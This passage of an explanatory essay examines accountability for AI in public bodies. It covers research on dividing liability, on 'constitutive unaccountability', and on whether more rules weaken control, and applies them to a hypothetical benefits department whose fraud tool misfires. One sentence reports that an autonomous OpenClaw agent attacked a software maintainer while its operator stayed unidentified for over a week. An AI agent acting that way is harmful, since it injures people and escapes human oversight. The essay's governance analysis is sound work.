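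That paper deliberately offers no concrete proposals, but Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The regulated organisation that uses the AI would keep the main responsibility.

Contracts could help with this. British financial firms must already ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. This requirement has encouraged suppliers to offer contract terms designed for the financial sector. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making similar promises about agents, because agents' unwanted actions are hard to predict.

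Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then carry out annual self-assessments and emergency exercises. A foreign supplier's government might object, and the supplier could face contradictory rules from several countries.

Microsoft helped pay for this research. The proposal to regulate suppliers hardly favours Microsoft, but leaving the main responsibility with customers does.

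Dividing responsibility carefully can be hard on victims. A claimant whose payments stopped might have to find out whether the fault lay in the foundation model, Bureau A's training or Bureau B's settings before she knew whom to blame, and each party could blame another. One engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

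The law can spare the claimant this search by separating who compensates her from who eventually bears the cost. A Jotwell review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability and for making whole enterprises liable. Under such a rule, the claimant would need to sue only the department, which might pay her full loss of $1,000 and then recover $300 from a contractor whose work caused 30% of it.

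Even with one central owner, somebody would have to explain what went wrong, which is hard for a department that doesn't know who was involved. Cen and colleagues say that mapping the links between organisations is a necessary step towards accountability.

### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues think that better standards and audits can't repair every failure. They use the term "constitutive unaccountability" for arrangements in which nobody could explain what happened, accept judgement and face consequences. They argue that such an arrangement has to change, because working harder within it won't help. They compare being accountable to being a company director. An institution's rules have to create that position and give it to someone, however much expertise she already has.

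They developed this idea from 15 papers and 27 interviews they had conducted with technical, legal and other specialists for a broader project. The result is a list of 20 conditions that can prevent accountability, each with a diagnostic question. One question is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harm, and another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. They tried the questions on one case, the open-source agent software OpenClaw, using three public sources, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

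That total overstates the problem, because some questions would get the same answer almost anywhere. One is whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person who can bear accountability. Another is whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. Bureau A's letter sorter would fail both, however well Bureau A ran it.

OpenClaw is also an extreme case. Nguyen and colleagues call it the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind and accept that its autonomy may partly explain the high total. For over a week, nobody could identify the operator of the agent that attacked a software maintainer, which was a serious failure but may have been a temporary one.

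They think an organisation can often fix confusion among its own teams by assigning responsibility clearly and tracking its systems. Other problems would require changes to liability law or commercial incentives, which powerful companies may resist. No reform can make an AI system feel remorse, so people have to answer for it or restrict its use.

Bureau E's problem is one of the fixable ones. The department could give somebody the agent, its password and enough time to learn how it works. This would count as changing the arrangement, so a supporter of named owners could accept nearly everything Nguyen and colleagues argue.

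### Can more rules produce less control?

Frimpong makes a more awkward suggestion for reformers, which is that adding rules could leave an organisation with less control over its AI. In this account, regulatory pressure leads organisations to add committees, policies and reviews, which can weaken control in four ways:

- Legal, compliance, technical and other teams each get some authority, and nobody has enough.
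- Ethics committees and policies make the organisation look responsible but can't stop a system.
- The organisation relies more on outside suppliers, including for the tools it uses to comply.
- People respond slowly in an emergency because too many of them have to agree.

The paper proposes this hypothesis but doesn't test it. Frimpong offers six exploratory propositions and asks other researchers to measure the gap between an organisation's formal governance and its actual ability to intervene.

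The slow response is plausible, because an official who must consult the lawyers, the security team and the chief AI officer will probably take longer to switch off a tool than one who can act alone. Reliance on suppliers has a simpler explanation than regulation, since few organisations could build their own foundation model even without regulation.

Rules can also increase control. The federal deadline in April 2026 seems to have led the Department of Labor to stop some high-impact uses of AI.

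Researchers could test Frimpong's case by finding a new rule that applied to only some agencies and measuring how long each agency took to stop a faulty model before and after it. If the agencies under the rule slowed down and the others didn't, the case would be much stronger. This would be better evidence than finding that heavily regulated organisations have less control. Banks and hospitals have many rules partly because their work is complicated and risky, and complicated systems are harder to control anyway. Even a slowdown wouldn't necessarily favour fewer rules. Frimpong doesn't oppose regulation, and wants regulators to check whether an organisation can actually intervene as well as whether it has the right documents.

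### What comparisons exist?

No published study seems to compare how often AI goes wrong under central and shared ownership. The nearest evidence concerns computer security. Maryland Smith (2020) describes a four-year study of 504 higher-education institutions, which found fewer security breaches at universities with centralised IT governance. Centralisation appeared to help more at universities with a wide mix of systems and vendors. The benefits department resembles those universities because it uses bought software, fine-tuned models and an agent built in-house.

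The study doesn't prove that centralising IT prevented the breaches, because universities that centralise may also differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on security. The result is also better evidence for central control of shared technology than for central control of every use, because a central team can recognise a stolen password without knowing anything about the department that lost it, but would need some knowledge of benefits law to recognise that a fraud flag is wrong.

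Most US hospitals that use predictive AI share responsibility for evaluating it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of these hospitals had more than one person or group accountable for evaluation in 2024.

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
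| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |

Chang and colleagues liken shared responsibility to the "three lines of defence" in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all help control risk. The comparison may be too generous, because in some hospitals each group may be relying on the others to control the risk. The survey can't show which is happening, because it didn't compare the results of hospitals with different arrangements.

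Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were more likely to report evaluating their models locally. A shared team may have helped them, but larger hospitals also did more evaluation, so the difference could instead come from having more money and staff.

### Who would stop Bureau B's fraud tool?

Suppose Bureau A retrains its letter sorter in May, and Bureau B's fraud tool runs on the same fine-tuned model. Letters reach the right team more often, but the fraud tool starts flagging people who have recently moved house, and Bureau B stops their payments.

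| Arrangement | Who would have to act? | What would they need to know? | What could they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | B's head, who owns the fraud use | That wrong flags are increasing | The fraud tool, but not A's new version |
| Central office | The office's reviewers | That B uses A's model, and how the new version handles B's cases | The fraud tool or the release of the new version |
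| Local owners and a shared-model team | B's head and the team | That wrong flags are increasing, and that the model has two users | B's head could stop the tool; the team could return B to the old version |
| Division by control | A for the retraining, B for the fraud use, the provider for any fault in its model | Which part caused the wrong flags | Only the part each controls |

With named owners, the head of B would probably hear about the problem from claimants asking where their money was. She might take weeks to connect their complaints with A's retraining, because A owns only the sorting and may not have told her it had retrained anything. But she could turn off the fraud tool the day the complaints arrived, without knowing the cause.

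A central office has the best chance of preventing the problem. It could test the new version on a fixed set of B's old cases before A released it, provided it knew that B used the model and the set included enough people who had moved. But it might respond more slowly once the harm had started. If the tool wrongly flagged ten people each working day, a committee that met every two weeks could let 100 people lose their payments before it acted.

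The shared-model team could keep B on the old version of the sorter while A uses the new one, which would be the least disruptive remedy. But if B had never reported using the sorter, the team would think A was its only user and let A retrain it.

Dividing responsibility by control would be more useful afterwards. A should have to explain why it gave no warning, if it knew about B's use, and B why it built a fraud tool on a letter sorter that another bureau could change. But this division would work poorly in an emergency, because A could refuse to restore the old version on the grounds that its sorter was working better than ever.

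Whichever arrangement the department chooses, B's head therefore needs the power to turn off the fraud tool without A's agreement or a committee's approval. Turning it off wouldn't restart anyone's payments, so her staff would still have to find every claimant the tool had flagged since the retraining and check each case. That would be much easier if B had recorded which model version produced each flag.
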